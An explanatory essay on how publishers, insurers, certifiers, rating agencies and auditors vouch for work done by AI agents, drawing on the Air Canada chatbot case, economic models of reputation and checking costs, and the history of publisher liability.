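# Third Parties That Vouch for AI Agents' Work: Publishers, Insurers, Certifiers, Raters and Auditors

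## What does it mean to vouch for an AI agent's work, and who does it?

Vouching for a piece of work means taking some responsibility for it, for the benefit of people who cannot easily judge it themselves. Publishers do this when they put their name on a book, insurers when they promise to pay for a builder's mistakes, and auditors when they sign a company's accounts. Third parties now offer the same service for work by AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. An agent may write a program, book a trip or negotiate a contract. It can produce more work than its buyers can check, and nobody can sue it or shame it for its mistakes.

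A dispute over an airline refund shows how a person or company becomes responsible for a machine's error. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and a page linked in the chatbot's reply excluded them. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the refund on 17 November and emailed the airline about it over the winter. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a settlement.

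In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate, and it had not explained why customers should have to check one of its pages against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

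The chatbot only answered a question, so it was not fully an agent. The decision leaves unclear whether it used AI at all, according to *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan. Either way, Air Canada was accountable, meaning that an identifiable party answered for the error, paid for it and so had a reason to prevent the next one. That reason was weak, because C$812 is a trivial sum for an airline.

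Moffatt also had two advantages that many buyers of agents' work will lack. The error came to light because airline staff and another page contradicted the chatbot, and the seller was a large company that could be found and had the money to pay.

### Why buyers look for a third party

Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer may be unable to judge, even after using it, whether it was the right one. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. For example, a patient who feels better after an operation still does not know whether it was necessary. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers who have paid for a repair may still worry that the work was unnecessary or never done. *The Economics of Credence Goods* lists software among its prime examples, and much of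 what agents produce is software. A program can pass every test on delivery and still contain a security hole that surfaces a year later.

This ignorance harms honest sellers as well as buyers. If buyers cannot tell careful work from careless work, they pay the same price for both. Careful work costs more to produce, so its sellers earn less or leave the market, and the average quality falls.

An intermediary is a party other than the maker and the buyer that vouches for a work, a product or a firm. It can hire experts whom a single buyer could not afford, and it can spread the cost of one inspection over thousands of customers. But the buyer seldom sees the inspection either, so the intermediary's approval is itself a credence good. The approval carries weight because of the intermediary's stake, which is whatever it loses if the thing it vouched for proves bad, such as future business,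 money, a licence or a deposit.

| Intermediary | What it inspects | What it promises | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A manuscript before release | The work meets the house's standards, and the house will correct errors | Readers and authors; damages in a lawsuit |
| Insurer | The customer's past losses and precautions | Money if a loss falls within the policy | The money it pays on claims |
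| Rating agency | A borrower's finances and the terms of its debt | An opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay | Investors' trust, fees, official recognition |
| Certifier | A product or process, often a sample, against a written standard | The thing met the standard when the certifier looked | Clients; its own accreditation |
| Auditor | A firm's records and its claims about itself | An opinion on whether the claims fit the evidence | Clients, its licence, damages in a lawsuit |

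Only the insurer agrees by contract to pay when things go wrong. Publishers, certifiers, raters and auditors suffer a loss if someone notices the failure, traces it to them and acts on it. The insurer's promise is also the narrowest, because it covers compensation and not the quality of the work. A payout two years later does little for a buyer who needed a correct legal memo, while a hospital buying software may want both certification and the right to compensation.

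Capture and rubber-stamping recur among all five kinds of intermediary. An intermediary is captured when it comes to serve those it judges instead of those who rely on its judgement. It rubber-stamps when it approves work without doing the check that the approval implies. A stake guards against both failures only if it is large enough, and economists have worked out a formal condition for how large it must be.

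### Why an agent's own record counts for little

A buyer might skip the intermediary and judge an agent by its past results, as eBay shoppers judge a seller by its ratings. Ratings inform shoppers only if the seller stays the same, and they deter bad conduct only if a bad rating hurts the seller. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that agents built on language models meet neither condition.

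Their argument starts from an agent's parts: a model, a prompt (the written instructions that set its role), tools and a memory store. The operator can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name, and a new prompt alone can make it behave like a different character. The model does not change as it works, and the operator can wipe the memory, which sits in an outside database, so a penalty may leave no trace in the agent it was meant to punish. An operator whose agent has earned a bad name can also start an identical one under a new name within seconds, at almost no cost.

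Companies that sell access to their AI models can replace a model without changing its name. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell model access, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model customers now use is the one that produced those results. The study covered only what outsiders can see, and the companies may well keep exact records in house, but buyers, insurers and certifiers are usually outsiders.

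Even an update that improves a model can make an agent's track record unreliable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six model updates on six standard tests and shows that a new version can score higher on average but fail particular questions that the old one got right. No single warning sign predicted which ones. A customer whose daily task is among the new failures would be worse off after the update. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes treating any change of model as an event that cancels past evidence and requires a new check. Track records would then reflect the current model, but they would be short because providers update often.

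Operators can also manufacture a good record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that earns an excellent score by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, so the score is no evidence of how it handles hard ones. Hu and colleagues add that an agent can complete thousands of trivial transactions in hours, then use the resulting reputation in one large dishonest deal.

Data from an open rating system suggest that operators do not even need to go to that trouble. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and reviewing agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can write to. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the registrations and reviews of more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 per cent of the agents had a valid registration file listing a service that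 a customer could reach, and the researchers flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as coordinated fakes. Fabricating or wrecking an agent's score cost a median of 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. On those two blockchains, more than three quarters of the rated agents had no valid review left after the flagged reviews were removed. These results are close to a worst case because anyone can register without proving who they are, so a marketplace that verifies its sellers should do better.

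Genuine reviews would not be enough either. In the theory presented in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a good record attracts business, and with it more of other people's money. A better record therefore gives its holder more to lose by cheating, but also more to steal. If a new identity is cheap and customers return quickly, the holder can profit by stealing and starting again, unless it would forfeit a large enough deposit.

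Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, and would rely instead on technical limits that constrain an agent before it acts. That conclusion is too strong for an agent with a known company behind it. Companies also replace their staff, their software and sometimes their owners, but their names keep their value because whoever owns the name is harmed when its reputation is damaged. An agent's record likewise belongs to whoever runs the agent, and it is worth very little unless buyers can find that party.

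*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) goes further and proposes giving agents something of their own to lose. An agent owns nothing in law, so a court that ruled against it would have nothing to take. The paper proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and an act would count as its own only if it carried the entity's digital certificate. That would tie each act to a human owner. It would also give the AIs in charge a reason to behave, because they need money and computing power for almost any goal and a judgement for damages would take some away. Hu and colleagues doubt that a sanction changes a model, but this proposal requires only that the AIs plan well enough to protect their resources. The paper also predicts that badly run A-corps would go broke and coherent ones would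 survive, but A-corps would need new law to exist, so this is untested.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

If an agent's record is a poor guide, someone has to check the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of what happens when checking becomes the scarce part of production. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work.)

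Their model places all tasks on a scale from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Having an agent do task *i* costs *i* ÷ *K*, where *K* stands for computing power and the knowledge that makes it useful. A firm gives the task to an agent when this cost is below *w*, a person's wage. As *K* grows, agents become cheaper than people for more and more tasks, and eventually for all of them.

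The cost of checking task *i* is *w* × *t* ÷ *S*. *t* is the time before a mistake would show itself, which is milliseconds for a program that will not run and years for a venture capital investment. *S* is the checker's stock of experience, which lets an expert spot a mistake before it shows itself. A firm pays for the check only if the cost is below *B*, the most it will spend on being sure. Computing power is not in this formula, so the growth in computing power that makes agents cheaper does not make checking their work cheaper.

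The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. If the wage is 1 and *K* is 0.5, agents are cheaper for half of all tasks. If *K* doubles, they are cheaper for all of them. If people can afford to check 40 per cent of tasks in both cases, the gap grows from 10 points to 60. The danger lies in the tasks that agents do cheaply and nobody can afford to check. The gap measures these only roughly, because some of the tasks that people can afford to check are ones that agents cannot yet do cheaply.

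Catalini and colleagues then let the number of good checkers change. People gain experience by doing routine work. As agents take over that work, *S* falls and checking becomes even more expensive, unless firms or schools pay for practice in some other form. Firms could have a second AI check the first at almost no cost, but if both have the same blind spots, the second will approve the first one's errors.

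The consequences for intermediaries depend on *B*. A firm that checks its agents pays the whole cost, but some of the benefits, such as better tools and shared knowledge of what goes wrong, reach everyone. A firm that skips the check keeps the savings and leaves much of the damage to others. Without intervention, firms therefore check too little. Strict liability or compulsory insurance makes them bear the damage and so raises the sum they will spend on checking. Catalini and colleagues predict that sellers of agents will then stop competing on the work itself, which anyone can buy for little more than the price of computing, and that profit will move to firms that can promise to pay if the result is wrong. Such a firm needs enough capital to survive the claims, and detailed records of past failures so that it can check cheaply. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in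 a few large firms of this kind.

The prediction is plausible but has little support. The model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and it assumes that agents displace the junior work from which people learn. It contains propositions and illustrative curves but no test on data. The three economists sketch the claim about profit in an extension, not as a proposition, and leave the full mathematics to a later version. In an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini gave his informed impression that for many tasks the friction already lies in "checking that the work is right and standing behind it".

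The gap will also differ a great deal between fields. Catalini and colleagues name protein folding and mathematical proof as areas where checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, so an agent's work there hardly needs a guarantor. The reply from Air Canada's chatbot was also easy to check, since one employee could have compared it with the airline's own page in a minute, but the airline had no reason to do so. A firm that insures outcomes could be in the same position, because it collects its fee now and nobody will notice a skipped check until the claims arrive.

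## When does fear of losing a good name keep an intermediary honest?

An intermediary that skips a check saves money now but risks losing future business. Economists have studied this trade-off since about 1980, first in ordinary firms and later in certifiers and rating agencies. In their models, a good name keeps a firm honest only if the future profit from that name is worth more than what the firm can make by cheating before anyone notices.

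### Why honesty has to be profitable

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assumed that managers care only about money and that buyers cannot judge the product before paying. They also assumed that buyers learn its quality afterwards, tell every other buyer at no cost, and never again trust a firm that cheated.

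Under ordinary competition, the threat of losing all future sales at once does not keep a firm honest. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of good work, so an honest firm makes no profit on its future sales and loses nothing if they disappear. A firm can profit once by selling poor work at that price. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can verify in advance, and nobody supplies anything better.

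Good work survives if its price stays above its cost, because an honest firm then has income to lose. Klein and Leffler describe this margin as "protection money" that buyers pay for performance. A low price is a warning, since a firm that charges too little would gain by cheating. Firms therefore can't compete for the margin by undercutting one another, so they spend money on things that become worthless if they lose their good name, such as a logo, costly shop fittings or advertising. This spending uses up the extra profit, but it works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

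The argument assumes that a disgraced firm cannot reopen in the same trade under a new name, but the operator of an AI agent can. It also assumes that nobody knows which year will be the firm's last. If buyers know, they will not trust the firm in that year, because it has no future sales to lose. That leaves it no future sales to protect in the year before, so buyers will not trust it then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this. A certifier whose licence will lapse on a known date has less reason to do its last checks properly.

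### The honesty condition

Suppose an honest intermediary earns a profit of *π* a year. Skipping the check saves it *s* this year. Buyers discover the skipped check with probability *p*, and if they do, they never come back. The intermediary values a dollar next year at *δ* dollars today, where *δ* is below 1. Its future profits are then worth *δπ* for next year, *δ*²*π* for the year after and so on, which adds up to *δπ* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Skipping the check puts that sum at risk with probability *p*, so the intermediary stays honest if

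*s* ≤ *p* × *δπ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

This condition is demanding. Suppose a certifier charges 80 for a job that costs 60 to do properly, so *π* is 20 and *s* is 60. If *δ* is 0.9, its future profits are worth 180 today. Skipping the check saves 60, a third of that, so the certifier stays honest only if buyers would discover the skipped check at least one time in three. If they would discover it one time in ten, the expected loss is only 18, and cheating pays. To make honesty pay at that rate, the yearly profit would have to rise from 20 to about 67, and the fee from 80 to about 127.

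Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper published in a journal in 1983, reached the same result by starting from the product's price. In the model, the margin on good work must equal the cost a firm could save by doing the minimum, multiplied by the interest rate between one sale and the next. A *δ* of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11 per cent, so a saving of 60 requires a margin of about 7 if discovery is certain and prompt. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the margin must be ten times as large, which gives the 67 again. Shapiro shows that a higher interest rate has the same effect as customers being slow to change their minds or sales being infrequent.

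Late discovery is just as damaging, because the intermediary can keep skipping checks until it is caught. The table uses the same invented certifier and assumes that discovery is certain but takes some years. All sums are in today's money.

| Years until discovery | Saved by skipping every check until then | Future profit lost | Yearly profit needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 180 | 7 |
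| 2 | 114 | 162 | 14 |
| 3 | 163 | 146 | 22 |
| 5 | 246 | 118 | 42 |
| 10 | 391 | 70 | 112 |

With a profit of 20, the certifier is honest if the truth takes two years to emerge but dishonest if it takes three. In Catalini and colleagues' model, mistakes that take long to appear are expensive to check for. The delay also weakens the incentive to check, so faults that surface slowly, such as hidden security holes, are a problem for both reasons.

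Two other results in Shapiro's paper apply to intermediaries. The first is that an enforced minimum standard lowers the margin that honesty requires, because a cheat can no longer cut quality to nothing. If a regulator made sure that every certifier did 40 of the 60 worth of checking, skipping the rest would save only 20, and at a one-in-ten chance of discovery the necessary profit would fall from 67 to 22. But customers who wanted a cheaper product could no longer buy it. The second result is that newcomers must sell careful work at the price of careless work until buyers have seen the results, and then recover that loss from their later margin. A new certifier of AI agents would likewise have to check carefully at a loss in its first years and recover the money later.

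### Bribes, high fees and a single certifier

So far the intermediary has cheated alone, skipping a check to save its cost. It can also be captured, meaning that the party it judges bribes it. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models both temptations.

In a simple model, a different producer brings one product to market each period. Its quality is a random number between 0 and 1, which is also the price an informed buyer would pay. Buyers cannot see the quality, so without certificates every product sells for the average, 0.5. A certifier then offers to measure the quality and publish it for a fee *f*. Only producers with a quality above 2*f* buy a certificate, and the rest sell without one at their own average, which is *f*. A producer with a worthless product can get *f* without a certificate or 1 with a certificate that falsely states a quality of 1, so it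 will pay a bribe of up to 1 − *f*. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the product, and a single false certificate ends their trust for good. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe against all its future fees.

Raising the fee increases the profit on each job but drives some producers away, so a monopolist would choose the fee that maximizes total profit. Strausz finds that an impatient certifier may need to charge more than that to stay honest. A higher fee keeps some fairly good products out of the certified group, which raises the price of uncertified products and lowers the largest bribe a producer would offer.

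In Strausz's formula, raising the fee above the monopoly level makes honesty only slightly easier to sustain. If inspection costs nothing and the whole bribe reaches the certifier, the monopoly fee of 0.25 keeps it honest at any *δ* of at least 0.857. The best fee for honesty, 0.29, lowers that threshold only to 0.854. Cutting the fee has a much larger effect, and a fee of 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.955.

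In the model, price competition also leaves a single certifier. A certifier with the whole market risks all its future fees when it takes a bribe, but can collect only one producer's bribe at a time. If two certifiers split the same jobs, each has half as much to lose and faces the same bribe. The same logic explains why producers hire outsiders. A producer who sells once in ten periods has little to lose by lying, while a certifier that serves ten such producers has work in every period. If inspection is free and bribes are costless, then once at least three producers take turns selling, an outside certifier needs less patience to stay honest than they would.

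Catalini and colleagues also expect a few large firms to dominate checking, but Strausz's prediction doesn't depend on any firm having an advantage in skill or records. It does assume that buyers always learn the truth and never forgive a dishonest certifier. Buyers with only one certifier to turn to may have little choice but to forgive it.

There is some evidence that an intermediary can regain business after its reputation suffers. The rating agency Standard & Poor's lost much of its business rating securities backed by commercial mortgages after a procedural mistake. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker compared its later ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same securities. They found that Standard & Poor's eased its standards and won back some of the lost deals over the same period. The timing does not prove that leniency brought the business back, but it is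 consistent with a market in which the companies that choose the agency want a good grade, whatever the investors who rely on the grade may want.

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting. Strausz concludes that this may make capture more likely, because it takes away some of the income that an auditor would lose if the public stopped trusting it. But the consulting contracts can also be the bribe, and Strausz notes the allegation that Enron's auditor, Andersen, received lucrative side deals in return for its favourable reports. The law's effect therefore depends on whether an auditor's consulting fees rely mostly on the public's trust, which strengthens its motive for honesty, or on one client's goodwill, which weakens it.

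### An honest certificate may reveal very little

A certifier that never lies can still leave buyers badly informed. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) found that in a range of settings a monopoly certifier earns most by revealing only whether a product meets some minimum standard, and can keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Strausz's products can illustrate why. If the certifier publishes exact scores at no cost to itself, its best fee is 0.25, half of all producers pay it, and the average profit is 0.125 per product. It could instead set a standard so low that every product passes. Buyers who assume that anything without a certificate is worthless will then pay 0.5 for a certified product and nothing for the others, so every producer will pay a fee of up to 0.5. The certificate gives buyers no new information, but at that fee the certifier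 earns four times as much as it would by publishing exact scores.

Real certifiers seldom go to that extreme, but many award only a pass or a fail and typically keep the exact results confidential. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company. The paper also contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star mark shows only that a home product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected consumption and cost.

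Lizzeri's result concerns a single round of trading in which each product's quality is already fixed. When sellers can choose how good to make the product, a certificate that reveals nothing would give them no reason to improve it. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* finds that a certifier raises quality in that case, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would get.

Imprecise certificates can help keep a certifier honest. Pollrich and Wagner point out in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a producer will pay a large bribe only if the best certificate is worth much more than the next one down, and coarser or noisier grades narrow that difference. In their model, a certifier that cares moderately about the future can stay honest only if its grades are imprecise, so a rule that forced it to publish everything could destroy the market.

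These models differ on the effects of competition. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know, which is good for buyers. In Strausz's model, it lowers the fees that make honesty worthwhile. A buyer comparing two certifiers of AI agents would therefore want to know how much each discloses and whether its fee could cover the cost of the check, because the cheaper one may offer a more detailed report without having done the work.

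### When the tempting business outgrows the rest

Most intermediaries do several kinds of work, and some kinds are easier to get away with doing badly. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a credit rating agency that grades both simple and complex products. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates grades every time. A similar danger arises in Gatta and colleagues' theory of agents' track records, because a better record gives its holder more to steal.

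The honesty condition gives a simplified version of the result. Suppose an agency earns 60 a year from simple work and 20 from each complex product, and skipping the check on a complex product saves 60, as before. Buyers discover the cheating one time in ten, *δ* is 0.9, and discovery destroys the whole business. With one complex product a year, skipping the check saves 60 but costs an expected 72 in future profit, so the agency is honest. With two, skipping both checks saves 120 and costs an expected 90, so it cheats. On these invented numbers, the agency stays honest only if at least 70 per cent of its profit comes from simple work.

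Mathis and colleagues offer some supporting evidence from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when the share of subprime mortgage securities (built from loans to riskier borrowers) that received a top rating kept rising, other things being equal. Their warning applies to any intermediary whose new line of business grows faster than its old ones, but both the model and the example above depend on a scandal in the complex line hurting the simple one.

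### A new kind of product

Hunt (2009) doubts that fear of losing a good name keeps a credit rating agency honest when it rates a new kind of product, because the agency has no reputation to lose on a kind of product it has never rated (*Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, *Columbia Business Law Review*). This argument does not depend on bribery, secrecy or a lack of competition.

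Suppose a good rating of a new product is worth $1,000 to an investor, and a bad one does $500 of harm by misleading the investor. If three ratings in four are good, the average rating is worth $625, so a sensible investor will pay for one even knowing that some are bad. An agency that knows it cannot rate the product well can still take the fee or decline the job. If it takes the fee, investors eventually see the poor results and pay less, or nothing, in later years, but the agency would have earned nothing in those years if it had declined. The honesty condition compares a saving with the future profit from honest work, and this agency has no such profit to lose because it does not know how to do the work.

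Hunt's conclusion assumes that a failure on the new product would not hurt the agency's other business much, that the agency has some idea its ratings are poor, and that it would not do better by waiting until it has learned to do the job properly.

Moody's, one of the three large American rating agencies, provides evidence that a failure in new business need not damage the old. In the second quarter of 2008 its worldwide revenue from rating structured finance (securities built from pools of loans) was 56 per cent lower than a year earlier, while its revenue from rating ordinary high-grade corporate bonds in the United States grew. Hunt argues that an investor who has followed Moody's ratings of Johnson & Johnson's bonds for decades learns little about those ratings from a failure on mortgage securities. Even some damage to the old business might have been worth risking, since structured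 finance supplied 54 per cent of Moody's rating revenue in 2006.

Waiting was unattractive because the new securities needed ratings to sell, so an agency that held back might have found no market to enter later. It would also have given up early income. At Moody's cost of capital, 11 to 12 per cent, the first seven years or so of a steady income are worth as much today as all later years combined, and a rating may take about that long to prove right or wrong.

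### The case that reputation is enough

Cole and Cooley's *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023) defends the older view that agencies' concern for their reputations produces sound ratings. In its model, an agency charges a fee for each rating and either does the research or issues a grade at random. At the end of the period, everyone can see how risky each borrower was. An agency that rates many borrowers at random will almost certainly get many of them wrong, so it can cheat only once. The condition above therefore applies with *p* equal to 1. The invented certifier with a fee of 80 and a cost of 60 meets it easily, because its future profits of 180 are three times the 60 it would save by cheating.

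In some versions of Cole and Cooley's equilibrium, competition does not remove the rating agencies' profit, because an agency that cut its price would no longer have a reason to do the research. They think this describes the rating business well, since three firms have long dominated it. The result holds whether the investor or the borrower pays for the rating.

Cole and Cooley blame inflated ratings on rules that let banks, insurers and pension funds hold only highly rated securities. An investor under such a rule may want a risky, higher-yielding asset with a safe grade, and will welcome an agency that supplies one. The grade is useful even to buyers who know it is wrong, so the agency does not lose them when its inflated grades are exposed. Cooley discloses that he once sat on the board of managers of Standard & Poor's ratings business.

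The defence does not hold for new products, however. Cole and Cooley accept that the agencies seem to have lost reputation only for the mortgage securities they misrated, and that this tilted the balance "sharply in favor of deviating". Hunt makes the same assumption about separate reputations. Cole and Cooley's conclusion that reputation seems to have produced accurate ratings for most of the agencies' work is compatible with Hunt's argument, which concerns only new products.

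A strong concern for reputation can make ratings worse even when nobody bribes the agency. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano 2012) models agencies that have either precise or poor information about a project and all want to look well informed. A monopoly with poor information may ignore its own findings and repeat what everyone already believes. An agency that faces competitors may contradict public opinion more often to seem knowledgeable.

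### Would a good name discipline those who vouch for AI agents?

Vouching for AI agents is a new product, so Hunt's assumptions are worth testing on it. An accounting firm or safety laboratory that starts to certify agents relies on a reputation it earned on other work. If Moody's experience is a guide, a firm whose certification failed would lose the agent business and little else, so its long history is less reassuring to buyers than it appears. A seller puts more of its reputation at risk when it sells agents' work under the same label as people's. Readers who find errors in a publisher's AI-written books cannot easily tell which of its other books to trust, and clients of an auditor that uses agents on ordinary accounts have the same problem. Labelling agents' work separately helps buyers choose, but it also limits the damage to the seller's reputation when that work is bad.

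A new company that certifies only agents has no older business to fall back on, so a scandal would end it. But if its profits are small, it has little to lose.

Some intermediaries will also know that their checks are weak. A certifier that relies on developers' published safety results, for example, must know of the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found between those results and the model in use. Another certifier may sincerely overrate its own tests, so no threat to its name will make it withhold approval. Mariano's model suggests a further risk that a certifier with poor tests will approve whatever agent the public already admires.

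Certifiers of AI agents have less reason to hurry than raters of mortgage securities did. Companies already sell agents without certificates, so a certifier that spent two years improving its tests would still find customers. Many of an agent's errors also come to light within days, while a bond may take years to default. A careful certifier that started late could therefore overtake a careless early one fairly soon, although it could not wait for agents to stop changing.

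Cole and Cooley's result is also more likely to apply to work whose errors are discovered quickly. If an intermediary vouches for thousands of refund decisions and customers can see which were wrong, the error rate will soon show if it checked none of them. It may not show if the intermediary skipped only the hardest two per cent. When a contract clause or a security hole causes harm three years later, it may never be possible to trace the harm to a missed check. An intermediary's good name should therefore be a better guarantee for an agent that handles refunds than for one that drafts contracts.

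Hunt proposes a "disclose or disgorge" rule for new products. An agency would have to give up its profits on a new type of product if its ratings turned out to be poor, unless it had warned buyers in advance that they might be. Because the rule takes away profit already made, it works even if the agency has no future business to protect. Hunt adds that the penalty may need to be a multiple of the profit if enforcement is imperfect. If the authorities caught one case in ten, the penalty would have to be about ten times the profit, which a small certifier might be unable to pay. Disclosure needs no capital, since a certifier that doubts its tests can say so on the certificate and let buyers decide what the certificate is worth.

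## What does a publisher's name promise when AI did the writing?

English law once required printers to put their names on books so that the state could trace the printers. It also required an official called a licenser to read each book before it was printed. Under a 1637 decree of the Star Chamber, a royal court, the licenser had to testify that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England or the government. The licence then appeared at the front of the book with the licenser's name (*The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, British History Online).

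Parliament revived this system after the monarchy returned in 1660. The government's other measures could only ban particular works or punish people after publication, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, a scholarly archive. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* required printers to put their names on every book, ballad, chart and portrait, and to name the author if the licenser asked. A printer who disobeyed forfeited the books, and officials could wreck the press and type. The licenser vouched for a book's contents, and the printer could be punished if it broke the law.

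The 1662 Act lapsed in 1695. The Unlawful Societies Act of 1799 made printers' names compulsory again but did not bring back licensers. It was a response to radical pamphlets that the government could not trace. Anyone who owned printing equipment had to register it, and every printed item had to carry the printer's name and address. Printers also had to keep a copy of each paper they printed for payment. C82's *Laws relating to printers* records that this duty survived the repeal of many older press laws in 1869. The Act did little to stop radical politics, which continued in more secretive groups.

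Meanwhile the name on a book had become useful to readers. The 1662 Act already forbade printers to forge the mark of anyone who held the sole right to print a book, which suggests that people looked for these marks. Booksellers, who often paid for the printing, put their names on title pages to tell people where to buy copies. A reader who liked one book could look for the same name on another, which gave the bookseller a reason to choose manuscripts with care. Modern publishers took over that role, and "imprint" now often means the brand under which a publisher issues its books. The imprint still identifies somebody to sue. It also suggests that an editor chose the manuscript and improved it, though no law requires either.

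### What a publisher stands to lose

American courts rarely enforce a publisher's promise of quality, which rests almost entirely on reputation. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. Putnam had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book. The federal appeals court ruled that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes, although it may choose to take one on. It also held that strict liability for defective products does not extend to the ideas in a book, and worried that such liability would discourage people from publishing.

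The judges remarked in an aside that other courts had reasonably treated aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart much as one uses a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed for. On that reasoning, the seller of a faulty program written by an AI agent could face claims that the seller of a faulty guidebook by the same agent would not. These remarks did not decide the case, so later courts need not follow them.

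Like the mushroom pickers, other plaintiffs have failed to hold publishers liable. In 1977 a company sued the publisher of an encyclopedia of chemicals, alleging that the book had overstated an ingredient's danger and so driven away customers. In *Demuth Development Corp. v. Merck & Co., Inc* (Neaher, 1977), the court called the claim novel, and the publisher escaped liability. Even when a publisher owes a duty of care, an injured reader has to prove that the text caused the injury (FindLaw, *Publisher Liability*).

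The Beardstown Ladies, an investment club in Illinois, became famous for a return of 23.4 per cent a year, which an audit later put at 9.1 per cent. Readers of their investment guide sued for the purchase price and punitive damages. The publisher replied, in the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that it had no duty to verify the facts in the book and had only repeated the club's own error. *N.Y. Court Dismisses 'Beardstown' Fraud Suit* (Reid, 2000) reports the publisher's victory in one of the two suits. A Californian appeal court had let the other go ahead because it regarded the words on the cover as advertising. A publisher may therefore face more legal risk from claiming to have checked a book than from not checking it.

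Libel is the main exception. Publishers are as liable for it as writers are, and a disclaimer at the front of the book does not protect them, according to Creative Nonfiction's *Legal Responsibilities of Publishers*. Large houses therefore pay lawyers to check risky manuscripts for libel, but they seldom pay anyone to check the other facts. ArtsJournal's *Is It A Publisher's Job To Make Sure Authors Are Truthful?* quotes the editor Robert Gottlieb as saying that it "would not be humanly possible" to check books as magazines check their articles. Cost is a real obstacle, but the contrast with libel suggests that publishers will pay for checking when they could be liable for the errors.

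Fear of embarrassment can still make a publisher act quickly. In 2018 a publisher recalled a foraging cookbook a few months after its release because of its advice on eating certain raw wild foods, including mushrooms. Foragers had warned about the recipes in Amazon reviews, the Star Tribune reported, and a BuzzFeed article had then spread health experts' concerns. The publisher acted without a court order, but only after customers had checked the advice.

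### When each extra article brings in a fee

Journals promise more than most publishers do, because they tell readers that other researchers have reviewed each article. The failure of Hindawi, a publisher of about 200 journals that the American company Wiley bought in 2021, shows how that promise can break. Hindawi's articles were free to read, and authors paid a fee for each one it accepted, so it earned nothing from a rejection. Hindawi expanded by publishing special issues, collections of articles on one theme overseen by a guest editor from outside the company.

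Paper mills, which sell fabricated articles to researchers who need publications, exploited Hindawi's special issues. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop wrote on her blog that these issues were "wide open to corrupt 'guest editors'" (deevybee, 2023). Once appointed, such an editor could invent the peer reviews and fill the issue with fabricated articles. Hindawi had in effect let people with no stake in its reputation decide what it published. Some mills also used the discounts that Hindawi gave to authors who could not afford the publication fee.

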